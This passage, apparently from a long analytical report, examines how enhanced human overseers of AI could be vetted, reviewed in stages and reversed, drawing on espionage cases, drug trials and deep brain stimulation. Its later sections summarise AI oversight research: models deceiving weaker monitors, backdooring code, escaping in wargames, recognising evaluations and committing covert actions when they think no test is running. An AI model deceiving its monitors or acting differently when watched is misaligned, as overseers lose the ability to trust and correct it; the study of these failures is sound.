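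The assumption of 10 bad candidates matters even more. The job offers extraordinary power and would attract people who want power. If 50 of the 1,000 had bad intent, the 80% screen would let 10 of them through, and the chance of at least one bad appointee would be about 22%, which is higher than with no screen in the original example. Nobody can know how safe the result is, because the true number of bad candidates is unknowable.

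How much a 5% risk matters depends on what one bad overseer could do alone. It would be alarmingly high if each overseer could release an AI system by herself. If a bad overseer needed several others to cooperate, most of the danger would come from her persuading them rather than from several bad candidates passing the same screen.

### Whether abler people are better at faking

The example also assumes that the project picks at random from those who pass. In practice it would pick the most intelligent. If intelligent people are better at beating the screen, the two bad candidates who got through would be more likely than the others to be picked.

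Research on job applicants gives some support to this worry. In *They Don't Do It Often, But They Do It Well*, Levashina, Morgeson and Campion (2009) studied real applicants who filled in a questionnaire about their past experience. Some questions asked about things that did not exist, so anyone who claimed experience with them had to be making it up. Applicants with higher mental ability were less likely to fake, but those who did fake gained more from it. In *The "g" in Faking*, Geiger and colleagues (2018) asked volunteers to answer personality questionnaires so as to look right for particular jobs. People with higher general mental ability tended to do this better.

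The first half of Levashina's result suggests that a very able group might contain fewer fakers, which is reassuring. But the applicants wanted ordinary jobs, and someone who has planned for years to get control of AI would not be put off by the small risks that deter an applicant from exaggerating. The second half suggests that the screen would be weakest against that person. Both studies cover only the normal range of ability, which is the right range for screening before enhancement. They provide little evidence about questionnaires that an overseer fills in after enhancement, and a project would be unwise to rely on those later questionnaires at all.

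Vetting officers can reduce the problem by relying less on what candidates say about themselves. A questionnaire in which the desirable answer is obvious ("Would you report a colleague who stole?") mostly tests whether the candidate wants the job. Records and witnesses are harder to fake, although checks that rely on them have also failed badly.

### Aldrich Ames

Aldrich Ames joined the CIA in 1962. By 1985 he was working in counterintelligence against the Soviet Union and was short of money after a divorce. That April he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered to sell secrets. He soon gave the KGB the names of most of the CIA's important Soviet sources, and at least ten of them were executed.

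Ames passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. By his own account, he asked the KGB how to beat the first, and it told him to sleep well and be friendly to the examiner. Meanwhile, he bought a house for $540,000 in cash and drove a Jaguar to work, on a salary of less than $70,000. A colleague who knew about his earlier money problems reported his new wealth in 1989. Ames had been telling people that his wife's family in Colombia was rich, and a CIA inquiry there seemed to confirm this. The investigation then moved slowly, and the FBI did not arrest him until February 1994, almost nine years after he started spying.

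Entry screening could not have caught Ames, because as far as anyone knows he had no intention of spying when he joined the CIA in 1962. Later monitoring could have caught him, since even an accountant with no knowledge of Soviet operations could have seen that he was spending far more than he earned. Today's automated financial checks might have raised an alert sooner, but somebody would still have had to investigate his story that the money came from his wife's family, and reject it. Ames was not especially clever, and colleagues knew him as a mediocre officer who drank too much. But he knew how the CIA looked for spies, because that was close to his own work, and an enhanced overseer could learn how she was being checked much more quickly than he did.

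### From a clean record to a trustworthy overseer

The case for relying on vetting before enhancement has three premises:

1. Investigators can measure the traits that matter, even in people who have strong reasons to hide them.
2. Those traits persist through enhancement.
3. They persist through years in office.

The first premise is partly true. Investigators can find a record of dishonesty or cruelty, and it is worth ruling out people who have one. They are much worse at finding bad intent that has never led to bad conduct. Klaus Fuchs is a harder case for vetting than Aldrich Ames, because he was already a spy when he reached Los Alamos.

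Evidence for the second premise comes mostly from ordinary life, where adult personality is fairly stable from year to year. That is weak evidence about people whose brains have been deliberately changed, and doctors have reported personality changes in some patients after deep brain stimulation. Even if MIRI is right that modest enhancement leaves basic motives alone, the same motives may lead to different conduct. An honest scientist may have avoided deceiving colleagues partly because she knew she would get caught, or because she never felt sure enough of being right to justify it. Enhancement could remove both reasons without changing her score on any test of honesty.

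The third premise fails for some people, as Ames shows, and it is less likely to hold for people with great power than for people in ordinary jobs. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 20 appointees has a 5% chance of going bad after taking office. Without any screening, the chance that at least one of them is bad from the start or goes bad later is about 71%. The 80% screen lowers this only to about 66%. Once a project has a reasonable entry screen, further effort is probably better spent on what happens after appointment.

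Vetting therefore deals mainly with concealed intent. It cannot detect value change that has not happened yet, though doctors can exclude people whose medical history makes it more likely and can record what each candidate was like before enhancement. The most useful evidence about corruption by office is how a candidate treated subordinates and critics when she last had power over them. Ordinary vetting does almost nothing against undetected error, since an alchemist who sincerely believed in his recipe would pass a background check and a polygraph. A project could instead check whether a candidate's past predictions came true and whether she admitted it when they did not, but no clearance system is designed to do this.

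### Criteria proposed on LessWrong

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, suggests looking for candidates with a long prosocial career, a high capacity for introspection, and good reports from close friends and relatives. It also suggests looking for physical signs of empathy, which AI systems might one day read from small facial movements, though it says that current models are not very good at this. The post concedes that even after this selection, people would still have to trust the candidate to be good.

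A commenter on the post thinks the list leaves out the most important criterion, which is whether the person has kept promises when doing so was difficult, required sacrifice and brought no expected reward. The commenter argues that kindness alone might not protect existing people from someone who has become vastly more capable. A kind person could come to believe that replacing the people alive today with other beings would create more happiness. Someone who keeps promises and has promised to look after those people has a reason not to act on that belief. The person replying in the thread agrees that the criterion matters but offers no principled way to select for it. They name Eliezer Yudkowsky as someone who has shown this kind of commitment and say that nobody else comes to mind as a good starting point. The criterion is not yet much use to a vetting officer because it has produced only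 one name, from within the community that proposed it.

A candidate's career and record of promises kept at a personal sacrifice are harder to fake than any interview or test, because most of the evidence dates from before there was anything to gain by faking it. Someone who spent the 2010s running a clinic in a poor country was not doing it to become an enhanced overseer. This advantage will not last if a project publishes its criteria and recruits for decades, since ambitious people can then build their careers to match. Kept promises can also be hard to verify, because a candidate who really expected no reward may have had no witness, and if she tells the story herself, she is asking for credit.

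Friends and relatives know things that no database contains. They may also be loyal to the candidate or stand to benefit if she gets the job, so investigators should choose the witnesses themselves and include a former spouse or a business partner who left on bad terms. Introspection is the weakest of these criteria because the main evidence for it is the candidate's own description of her mind. An advantage of this vetting is that investigators don't need to understand AI, but someone still has to decide what counts as "prosocial". The US guidelines can use allegiance to the United States as a criterion, but an international project would have to agree on what its overseers should be loyal to.

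### Whether anyone may restrict access

Vetting before enhancement assumes that somebody can refuse the enhancement to those who fail. Benson-Tilsen doubts this in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. He does not allow defenders of enhancement to assume that only morally good people will get it, because he thinks restricting access is largely infeasible and ethically very fraught. He does not claim that anyone who develops a method must share it immediately, but he sees a strong moral reason to share it. He also sees a political one, since withholding it would cause a great deal of conflict and people would be justified in objecting. He thinks this applies most strongly to reprogenetics, his favoured method, because companies already sell embryo screening to parents who want to lower their children's risk of disease. He also assumes open access because the case for enhancement is stronger if it helps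 even under that condition.

MIRI answers that the emergency justifies some exceptions. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* refers to a "crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses" and accepts that this raises practical and ethical issues, but weighs them against the risk that superintelligence kills everybody. This argument will persuade only people who already share MIRI's view of the risk. Governments have also often used emergencies to justify privileges that outlasted the emergencies.

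A better reply for those who want a small selected team is to separate enhancement from authority over AI. Enhancement could be open to everyone while a vetting body decides which enhanced people get that authority, much as anyone may study law without having a right to become a judge. This answers most of the ethical objection, and it is feasible, since states routinely restrict access to powerful posts. It does not stop enhanced people who fail the vetting from building dangerous AI elsewhere, so it still needs the halt on frontier development that MIRI wants.

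The reply also gives up the main advantage of vetting early. If people are enhanced first and apply for the office later, the vetting body assesses them only after the understanding gap has opened. Investigators could still use records and witnesses from before the enhancement if a candidate was enhanced as an adult, but not if her parents used reprogenetics, because she was never unenhanced. Her school reports and her friends' testimony would all describe someone who might already have been cleverer than the people judging her. Open access would at least allow some vetting officers to be enhanced too.

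## Enhancing in stages, with a review at each stage

An enhanced vetting officer might be only a little less able than the people she vets. Staged enhancement applies this idea to a whole programme by raising ability in small steps. Nobody takes the next step until they have passed an evaluation of the last one. MIRI wants something similar, since the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes slow enhancement one of its conditions. A slow pace gives checkers more time, but they still need to know what to look for and what to do if they find it.

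### Bostrom's review panel

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known version in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a part of chapter 12 called "Institution design" (from p. 202). He describes it for brain emulations, many of which work together as one system:

1. A few of the agents receive a new enhancement.
2. A panel of their peers, none of whom has had it, studies the effects.
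3. If the panel finds the enhancement safe and sees no sign of corruption, the other agents receive it too.
4. Any agents found to be corrupted get no further enhancement and take no part in key decisions, at least until the system has advanced far enough to take them back safely.

Bostrom accepts that corrupted agents might gain some advantage from the enhancement, but he expects them to have trouble seizing power because they would be a small minority in an institution that the others run. The whole group becomes more capable over time, and the judges at each step are only slightly less capable than the agents they judge.

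Software makes such a scheme much easier. An operator could copy an agent before enhancing it, keep the original for comparison, and put the enhanced copy through a test many times without letting it remember any of them. Shulman, a researcher who wrote about emulations for MIRI, expected most alterations to impair them, and thought that experimenters could explore the possibilities anyway because they could delete the failures. (Whether anyone should delete a copy of a person is another matter.)

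A project with living volunteers can do none of this. The panel has no original to compare the volunteer with, only records of what she used to be like and colleagues who were always different from her. It also cannot delete or pause anyone. Suppose a project with 20 members enhances four of them and three turn out to be corrupted. The project can bar the three from decisions, but if they have committed no crime, they can leave and join an AI company. Three out of 20 is also a much larger share than a few agents among thousands.

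Living panel members also have their own interests. They are next in line for the enhancement if the panel approves it, so those who want it have a reason to overlook a problem. The steps also take longer. With reprogenetics, each one takes a generation. An implant or drug might allow a step every two years, including time for observation, but 20 steps would still take 40 years. MIRI hopes for years or decades of research by enhanced people, and a long series of reviews would use up much of that time before the most capable of them had started.

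### The argument as an induction

In mathematics, a proof by induction shows that a claim is true of the first case and that whenever it is true of one case it is true of the next, so it must be true of all of them. The argument for staged enhancement has the same form:

1. The people at the starting stage are sound, meaning that they have good aims and good judgement.
2. Each step is small enough for people at the previous stage to judge those who have taken it.
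3. Their judgement is correct, so a person passes only if she is still sound.
4. Therefore the people at the last stage are sound, however much more they understand than the people at the first.

If the premises are true, nobody ever has to judge someone far more capable than they are. The original checkers would never understand the final overseer, but they could trust her through a chain of people who each understood the next.

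The starting premise depends on vetting, which sometimes lets a bad candidate through. A review panel is unlikely to catch that mistake because it looks for change. If someone hid her intentions before enhancement and still hides them afterwards, comparing her with her old records will show nothing wrong. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, asks whether a project could start without this premise. A chain of reviews like Bostrom's is hard to make work without a sound majority at the start.

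The premise about small steps has some support. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, suggests that control is probably easier when the controller is cognitively more similar to what it controls. But a project would measure its steps in ability, perhaps five IQ points at a time, while the panel needs them to be small in their effect on motives. Nobody knows how changes in ability relate to changes in motives. Human brains cope fairly well with ageing and minor injuries, which were common throughout our evolution, but they might not cope with an engineered change. Some methods are also hard to divide into steps. A surgeon could switch on an implant's connections a few at a time, but a treatment that edits a gene in a patient's brain cells makes the whole change at once.

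The premise about correct judgement is the hardest for the panel to satisfy, because there must be no corruption whenever the panel finds none. Suppose the panel studies five enhanced volunteers and finds them all sound. An enhancement that corrupts 45% of recipients would still produce five sound volunteers about one time in 20. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, the panel would need about 300 volunteers without a single failure, and it would have to judge every one of them correctly.

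### Harms that a staged trial catches

Drug trials have the longest record of staged exposure to an unknown intervention. In March 2006 a research unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London gave an antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy men, the first people ever to receive it. The dose was one five-hundredth of an amount that had done monkeys no apparent harm. Staff started the infusions only about ten minutes apart. Suntharalingam and colleagues, who treated the men, reported in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412* (2006) that all six had a severe inflammatory reaction within 90 minutes of the infusion. They became critically ill and their organs began to fail, though all survived.

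Later that year, an expert group appointed by the British government recommended that researchers testing new high-risk drugs should dose one volunteer and then wait before dosing the next. The European Medicines Agency adopted similar advice in 2007. If the London unit had waited a day after dosing the first man, it would probably have injured one person instead of six.

Staggered dosing protects against this kind of harm because the harm appears quickly and is obvious. The doctors did not need to understand the antibody to see that the men were desperately ill, and the men had no reason to hide it. If an enhancement caused seizures, psychosis or sudden aggression, a panel of ordinary doctors could likewise catch it after the first volunteer.

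Reviews between stages can miss harms that develop slowly. In a French trial of the drug BIA 10-2474, 84 volunteers had taken the drug in earlier stages without serious harm. In January 2016 another group began taking 50 mg a day, and on the fifth day one man went to hospital. Staff gave the rest of his group another dose the next morning. The first man died, and several of the others developed neurological symptoms. The harm seems to have built up over repeated doses, so the good results from the earlier stages were less reassuring than they looked. The later injuries also show that a review only helps if someone stops the trial when a warning sign appears.

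Changes in what people want are even harder to notice. Dopamine agonists are drugs that relieve the movement problems of Parkinson's disease, and the newer ones reached the market after ordinary staged trials. Doctors later noticed that some patients taking them gambled, shopped or sought sex compulsively. In *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (2010), Weintraub and colleagues surveyed 3,090 patients and found such a disorder in 17% of those taking a dopamine agonist and 7% of the others. Trials designed to measure tremor and stiffness were unlikely to detect this, since patients may not mention gambling if they are ashamed of it or see it as their own choice. An enhancement project would know to ask about motives, but the people it asked might not think anything was wrong.

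A review held before an overseer has any power cannot reveal whether power will corrupt them. A project could give volunteers a little more authority at each stage, along with a little more ability. The panel would then see how they handled the authority, but if someone's behaviour got worse, the panel would have trouble telling whether the implant or the promotion had caused it.

### How small errors add up

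If a review panel gets everything right 99% of the time, the chance that all 20 steps of a project are sound is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. With 10 steps that are each 95% safe, the chance is about 60%. To be 99% sure of the overseer at the end of 20 steps, the project would need each step to be about 99.95% safe, or one failure in 2,000. A panel could not establish that figure by studying a handful of volunteers.

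Multiplying like this is correct if 99% is the chance that a step is sound given that all the earlier ones were. If 99% is the chance for each step considered separately, the answer depends on how often failures occur together. If the only thing that could go wrong is a flaw in the psychological test that every panel uses, and the chance of such a flaw is 1%, then either all 20 steps fail or none do, and the last stage has a 99% chance of being sound. If no two failures ever happen together, the 1% risks add up to 20%, and the last stage has an 80% chance of being sound. For 10 steps at 95%, the same reasoning gives anything from 50% to 95%.

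When failures tend to occur together, a chain that needs every link is therefore more likely to hold. But a committee may need only one member to notice a problem, and shared errors make it more likely that everyone misses it, so they are still dangerous within a group of enhanced people.

A real project could not expect every step to be equally safe. The early steps would keep people within the range of ability that psychologists and doctors already know, but the later ones would take them beyond it. If each of the first ten steps has a 99% chance of being safe and each of the next ten has a 95% chance, the chance that all twenty are safe is about 54%.

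### Chains of AI overseers

AI researchers have studied a similar chain, in which people use a trusted weak AI system to check a stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) call this nested scalable oversight and try to estimate how often it would work. They had 14 language models play games in which one side, the "Houdini", tries to get something past the other, the "Guard". They measured the models' general ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player with a 400-point lead is ten times as likely to win as to lose.

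By pairing models of different ability, they could fit lines showing how skill at deceiving and at catching deception each change as general ability increases. They then used the lines to estimate the Guard's chance of success when the strongest Houdini is 400 points above the first Guard:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly killing the others | 13.5% |
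| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden malicious change to a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The figure for debate looks best, but a judge who tossed a coin would score 50%. All four figures are based on the best number of steps for each game, and they get worse as the gap widens.

Stronger models were not always better deceivers. In Backdoor Code, they produced more hidden changes that worked, but each working change was no harder to detect than one from a weaker model. In Mafia, extra ability helped the villagers more than it helped the killer. Greater intelligence may likewise help people more as checkers than as deceivers, at least in some tasks.

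Engels and colleagues calculated the results for chains and did not run any. Let *g* be the gap in general ability between the first Guard and the last Houdini, and *d* the gap between them in skill at the game itself. If both kinds of skill rise at the same rate as general ability, the chance that a chain of *n* equal steps succeeds is

(1 + 10^((d − g + g/n)/400))^(−n)

The important quantity is *g* − *d*, a Guard's lead over a Houdini of equal general ability. The table uses this formula with *d* fixed at 300 points and *g* at 1,000, 500 and 200. A direct check succeeds about 15% of the time in all three cases.

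| Guard's lead at equal ability | One step | Two steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 points | 15% | 58% | 76% |
| 200 points | 15% | 18% | 8% |
| −100 points (the Houdini leads) | 15% | 6% | 0.1% |

Extra steps help a lot when the Guard has a large lead. When the lead is small, two steps are slightly better than one, but six are worse, because each step adds another chance to fail. When the Houdini leads, a single direct check works best. Staging is therefore a good idea only if catching a deceiver of equal ability is clearly easier than deceiving.

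The evidence on how well people detect lies is discouraging. Bond and DePaulo reviewed studies of lie detection in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) and found that people told truth from lies correctly 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Most of these studies asked people to judge short statements by strangers. A review panel should do better because it would have months, medical records and witnesses, though Aldrich Ames spied for Moscow for years before his CIA colleagues found out.

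The estimates for AI systems are also uncertain. The strongest and weakest of the 14 models were only 274 points apart, so the figures for a 400-point gap come from extending the fitted lines beyond the data. The researchers told the models to deceive, and catching a model that follows such an instruction may be different from catching one that has its own reasons to deceive. They also treated the steps as independent, but warn that an error at one step could make errors at others more or less likely.

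Later work gives more reason for hope about individual steps. In *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents*, Kale, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested AI monitors that checked records of other AI systems' actions for secret misbehaviour. A better way of splitting up and summarising long records could allow a weaker model to monitor a stronger one reliably. However, the monitors became much less reliable when the system they were watching had information about them.

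### When the subject recognises the test

That last finding matters for staged enhancement because the volunteers will always know that the panel is watching, which makes it unclear what passing a review shows.

Suppose that one volunteer in ten comes out of a step corrupted, and that the panel passes 95% of the sound volunteers and 20% of the corrupted ones. A volunteer who passes then has about a 2% chance of being corrupted, down from 10%. But if the corrupted volunteers know what the panel wants to see and can produce it, they also pass 95% of the time, and a volunteer who passes still has a 10% chance of being corrupted.

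AI developers already face this problem. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human comparison group. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but Schoen and colleagues found evidence that recognition can affect behaviour in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI models to avoid covert actions such as withholding information from users, and in one model the rate fell from 13% to 0.4%. After training, the models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers removed these remarks from the reasoning, covert actions became more common, so part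 of the improvement may have come from recognising the test.

Hua and colleagues (2025) describe a possible remedy in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*. They trained a model to behave differently in tests, then altered its internal activity while it ran so that it behaved as it would in ordinary use, even when the prompt contained a clue that it was in a test. Nobody can do this to a person, though an operator might achieve something similar with one of Bostrom's emulations by restarting it with no memory of earlier tests. A living volunteer remembers every review and can compare notes with earlier volunteers.

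The analogy is limited because a language model meets each test as a piece of text, while a panel can observe a volunteer for years, including when she is tired, ill or angry. Few people can keep up an act for that long in front of colleagues and family. The panel can also use tests that look like ordinary life. For example, it could have a junior colleague send her confidential results, apparently by mistake, and see whether she reports it. If the panel does this often enough that she can never be sure which situations are real, she has a reason to behave well in all of them. But a cleverer volunteer will be better at spotting staged situations, so this kind of test gets weaker with every step.

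She might also start to treat real situations as staged. After a dozen fake emergencies, she could respond too calmly to a real one.

### Gandhi and the pill

A chain of reviews can go badly wrong even if every panel is accurate and nobody deceives anyone. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would make him a murderer. Gandhi refuses because he does not want people to die. But he accepts a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to kill, since he would still be a pacifist and could give the money to charity. He is then offered another million dollars to take another such pill.

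The original Gandhi might want to stop after five pills, when he still has 95% of his reluctance to kill. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill has already taken five, so he cares a little less about pacifism. Going down to 90% does not seem so bad to him. If each Gandhi is comfortable with a successor who is 5% more willing to kill, nothing stops the process, and he ends up killing everyone he meets.

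The same thing could happen with review panels in place of the later Gandhis. Each panel compares the newly enhanced people with itself, correctly finds a small change in values, and correctly reports that it does not mind. After 20 rounds, the overseer might have aims that the first panel would have found horrifying. The induction fails because each panel judges whether the next group is "sound" by its own standards, and those standards change over the rounds.

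Real enhancement might change people's values less than the pill, which always pushes in the same direction. If each step shifted some value by 5% at random, up or down, the typical total shift after 20 steps would be about 22%, because many of the shifts would cancel. But some of the shifts may go the same way, because people who come to value their new abilities highly will be keener to take the next step, and they will then sit on the panels that judge it.

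Alexander's remedy is a Schelling fence, a limit that people commit in advance to defend. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. An enhancement project could likewise fix the total number of steps at the start and give control of the equipment to people outside it. MIRI's plan suits such a limit. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that enhanced researchers need only enough ability to work out how to build a superintelligence safely, so they would not have to keep their minds intact while growing into vast superintelligences themselves. But nobody knows in advance how much ability that takes. If the researchers reach the limit and report that the problem needs one more step, they may well be right, but the earlier steps could also have made them want another, as five pills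 would make Gandhi want a sixth.

### A panel that stays behind or a panel that moves up

The project has to choose whether the same unenhanced people judge every stage or whether each stage judges the next.

A fixed panel keeps the original standards. It can compare the overseer with the person she was at the start and notice when many small changes have added up to a large one. Its members won't be enhanced themselves, so they have less reason to be lenient. But the understanding gap grows with every step, until the panel is as poorly placed to judge her as Cotra's eight-year-old is to judge adults.

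The main attraction of Bostrom's scheme is that the panel moves up one stage behind the people it judges, which keeps the gap between them small. But the panel also inherits whatever went wrong earlier. Suppose that each of 20 steps has a 1% chance of letting through some corruption, and that every later review has a 50% chance of catching it. The chance of ending with no undetected corruption is then about 98%, compared with 82% without the later reviews. This assumes that the later reviewers are sound. If the corrupted people conduct the later reviews, they will not report the corruption, and the chance falls back to 82%.

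A commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* proposes combining the two. A person who modifies herself would leave behind an earlier version of herself to examine the result, and a much older version could pass its judgements to an intermediate one that still has the power to change course. The commenter adds that this works much better if the modified version stays open with the evaluator about what she is like. That is a lot to require, because openness is one of the things corruption would remove.

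The proposal also assumes that earlier versions continue to exist, which would be possible only with emulations. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* discusses preserving minds as emulations so that people could consult them about choices far in the future. Such a mind could serve as a panel member who never changes. Living panel members grow old, revise their opinions and have to choose successors. Over 40 years, the views of even an unenhanced panel would drift, although probably no more than those of other institutions.

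With living people, the nearest equivalent is to require approval from two panels. One panel, a stage behind the overseer, would examine her reasoning. The other, unenhanced, would check facts it can observe, such as how many steps she has taken, how she treats her staff, and whether she answers a set of moral dilemmas as she did before her first enhancement. The unenhanced panel can see that an answer has changed but not whether the change is an improvement. Suppose she once said she would never deceive a government to prevent a war, and after ten steps she says she would. She may have seen something the panel cannot. If the panel accepts her explanation, it is relying on her judgement again, and if it halts her enhancement, it may lose its best researcher even though her new answer is right.

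The commenter would not make any such rule permanent, and thinks some version of the person must always be able to rewrite the whole arrangement, because otherwise it will eventually become "a stupid broken formality". Many rules that outlive their authors do end up this way. But if the enhanced person can rewrite the arrangement, she can also remove the fence, as Gandhi would have done at the sixth pill.

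Neither panel can do much about the steps the overseer has already taken. If a panel refuses her the next one, she keeps all the ability she has gained so far, unless doctors can reverse the earlier steps.

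## Reversible enhancement

If doctors could return an overseer to ordinary ability whenever necessary, a mistake in vetting would do less harm, and a panel that found a stage of enhancement had failed could reverse it as well as refuse the next one. Whether a "reversible" enhancement would allow this depends on what the word means. In *No going back?*, the philosopher Jonathan Pugh (2019) distinguishes two senses. In the weaker sense, a change is reversible if it is not permanent. In the stronger sense, which he calls "full-blooded" reversibility, people must also have some control over whether and when the change ends. A cold is reversible only in the weaker sense, because it goes away but nobody can decide when. The same would be true of an enhancement that faded at some unknown time in the next two years, which would be little use to a board that discovered its overseer had been lying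 and needed to end the enhancement immediately.

Pugh, writing about patients, treats a procedure as more or less reversible depending on how many of its effects people can undo and how much those effects matter. A project might want to undo an overseer's raised ability, the knowledge and habits she gained while she had it, and what she did during that time. Suppose that in three years with an implant she has found a hole in the laboratory's security, learned which board members give way under pressure, and released an AI system that thousands of people have copied. Switching off the implant might stop her from finding another hole, but she would still remember the first one and know which board members to pressure, and people would still have their copies of the AI system.

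Reversing an overseer's enhancement cannot undo what she did while enhanced. A project can only limit those acts in advance, for example by making her decisions take effect after a delay in which other people can cancel them. It would also have to change its passwords on the day it ended the enhancement.

### What each method can undo

The body clears drugs on its own, but at very different speeds. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D’Sa, 2025) gives half-lives for psychoactive drugs ranging from a few hours to several weeks. A half-life is the time the body takes to remove half of the remaining drug. A drug with a half-life of three hours falls below 1% of the original dose within 21 hours, while one with a half-life of two weeks takes 14 weeks. Only drugs that clear quickly offer much control over timing, and they may still cause lasting changes in the brain or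 withdrawal symptoms.

Stimulation from outside the skull is given in sessions, and the operator can cancel future sessions but cannot undo one already given. Meier and D'Sa note that the effects of magnetic stimulation and electroconvulsive therapy last longer after treatment than those of an implanted stimulator, which makes quick comparisons impractical.

An implant can be switched off, but Richter (2026) points out in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* that turning a device off is much easier than reversing the surgery that put it there. One advantage of an implant that linked the brain to an outside computer is that cutting the link would also remove the overseer's access to whatever knowledge the computer held, while she would keep what she had learned herself.

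Gene editing in adult brain cells would be close to permanent. A second edit might restore the original sequence in some cells, but it would not undo any connections those cells had formed in the meantime. Someone whose parents used reprogenetics has no earlier, unenhanced state to return to.

Emulation is the only method that could undo knowledge and habits completely. An operator would stop the current version of the overseer and start a copy stored before the enhancement. The restored copy would know nothing of the intervening years, including what had gone wrong. The current version might see this as being killed, with some justification. She could also defeat the arrangement by hiding a copy of herself.

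| Method | Raised ability | Knowledge and habits |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-acting drug | Ends within about a day | Remain |
| Slow-acting drug | Fades over weeks or months | Remain |
| External stimulation | Fades after the last session, at an uncertain rate | Remain |
| Implant | Mostly ends when someone switches it off | Remain, except what an outside computer holds |
| Gene editing in adults | Probably permanent | Remain |
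| Emulation with a stored copy | Ends when an operator restores the copy | Disappear |

*Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018) identifies another useful property of drugs by comparing them with implants. A patient on medication decides every day to take another dose, often when the last one has weakened. An implanted stimulator runs until somebody stops it, so the patient usually decides whether to continue while under its influence.

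A project could make an implant's effects temporary, like a drug's, by adding a timer that switches it off every month unless someone outside renews it. The board would then never have to take the ability away from an unwilling overseer, because she would lose it unless the board acted. The board could let the ability lapse without understanding her reasons for wanting to keep it. The overseer would have to be unable to reprogram the timer, and a sudden stop would have to be medically safe.

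### Evidence from deep brain stimulation

Deep brain stimulation is the closest existing thing to an enhancement that can be switched off. Surgeons place electrodes in the brain and connect them to an implanted battery. *Deep brain stimulation* (Lozano, Lipsman and colleagues, 2019) reports that more than 160,000 people had undergone the procedure by 2019, most of them for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. It has not greatly increased their cognitive ability, so it provides evidence about reversal and personality changes but not about the effects of such an increase.

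For many patients, the effects of stimulation on movement and mood stop soon after the current stops. Meier and D'Sa put the delay at up to a few hours. Other effects last longer. The electrodes scar the tissue around them, and Pugh cites a report of two patients treated for chronic pain who developed epilepsy. He also discusses work by Diana Ruge and colleagues on patients with movement disorders who had received stimulation for more than four and a half years. Some kept the benefit after doctors switched the device off, possibly because their brains had reorganised. An earlier study had found no lasting benefit after six months of stimulation.

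Pugh is not much troubled by this, because the lasting effect was a benefit and the patients had years to get used to it or stop. It is a bigger problem for a project that relies on reversal as a safeguard. Switching the device off would work best in an overseer's first months, when she had done little and had little power, and might work least well after years in office. Regular periods with the device off might slow this loss of reversibility, but nobody has tested this.

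Researchers disagree about how often stimulation changes personality. In 2018 the ethicist Frederic Gilbert and two co-authors argued that ethicists had written extensively about such changes on very little evidence. By their count, only 12.5% of first-hand studies provided significant support for a link, and all eight that had investigated it lacked a control group. Pugh and colleagues replied that the changes do seem rare outside psychiatry but matter a great deal to the people who have them.

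The patients' own accounts vary. In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, 49 people with Parkinson's disease named the characteristics they were most afraid of losing, and they and their care partners rated these characteristics higher after treatment than before. In *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a few patients or relatives said the patient had become more impulsive, irritable or selfish. Some of these changes disappeared within months and others remained. *Becoming more oneself?* reports interviews with 18 people treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some felt more like themselves than before, while others noticed behaviour that seemed alien to them.

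Pugh and colleagues explain that switching the device off often cannot show whether the current directly causes a change. Suppose a patient moves freely and becomes selfish when the device is on, and both effects vanish when it is off. The current may have made him selfish directly, or he may have become selfish because he was no longer ill and dependent on his family. Comparing his behavior with the device on and off would give the same result in both cases.

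They think this question matters little for treatment, since the patient and his family have to live with the change whatever caused it. It matters more for an enhanced overseer. If she is willing to deceive a government only while the implant is on, the board still cannot tell whether the current damaged her scruples or gave her a real insight, because switching off the device would reverse either effect.

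### The same person with the device on and off

In 2004, Leentjens and colleagues described a Dutch case of a man with Parkinson's disease whose stimulator let him move but made him so manic that he could not make competent decisions. With it off, he was lucid but severely disabled. He could live in a nursing home with the device off or in a psychiatric ward with it on. His doctors switched it off and explained the choice, and he chose to have it switched back on.

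The doctors' procedure, which let the patient decide about his future only when he could think clearly, is the simplest model for checking an enhanced overseer. But the doctors knew which state that was, because a manic patient does worse on ordinary tests of competence, while an overseer would do better on all of them with her device on. The case also gives reason to doubt that a person's original self would stop the enhancement, since the patient, when lucid, knew what the device did to his mind and chose it anyway.

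Meier and D’Sa consider the harder case of a patient who is competent in both states but decides differently in each. Their invented example is Ruth, who has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. When her stimulator is on, her mood is low, and she prefers a simple operation that would make her more comfortable without removing the cancer. When it is off, she feels able to face a more demanding operation that might save her life. Meier and D’Sa propose that doctors offer such patients the chance to make important decisions twice, once in each state. If the two decisions agree, no further step is needed.

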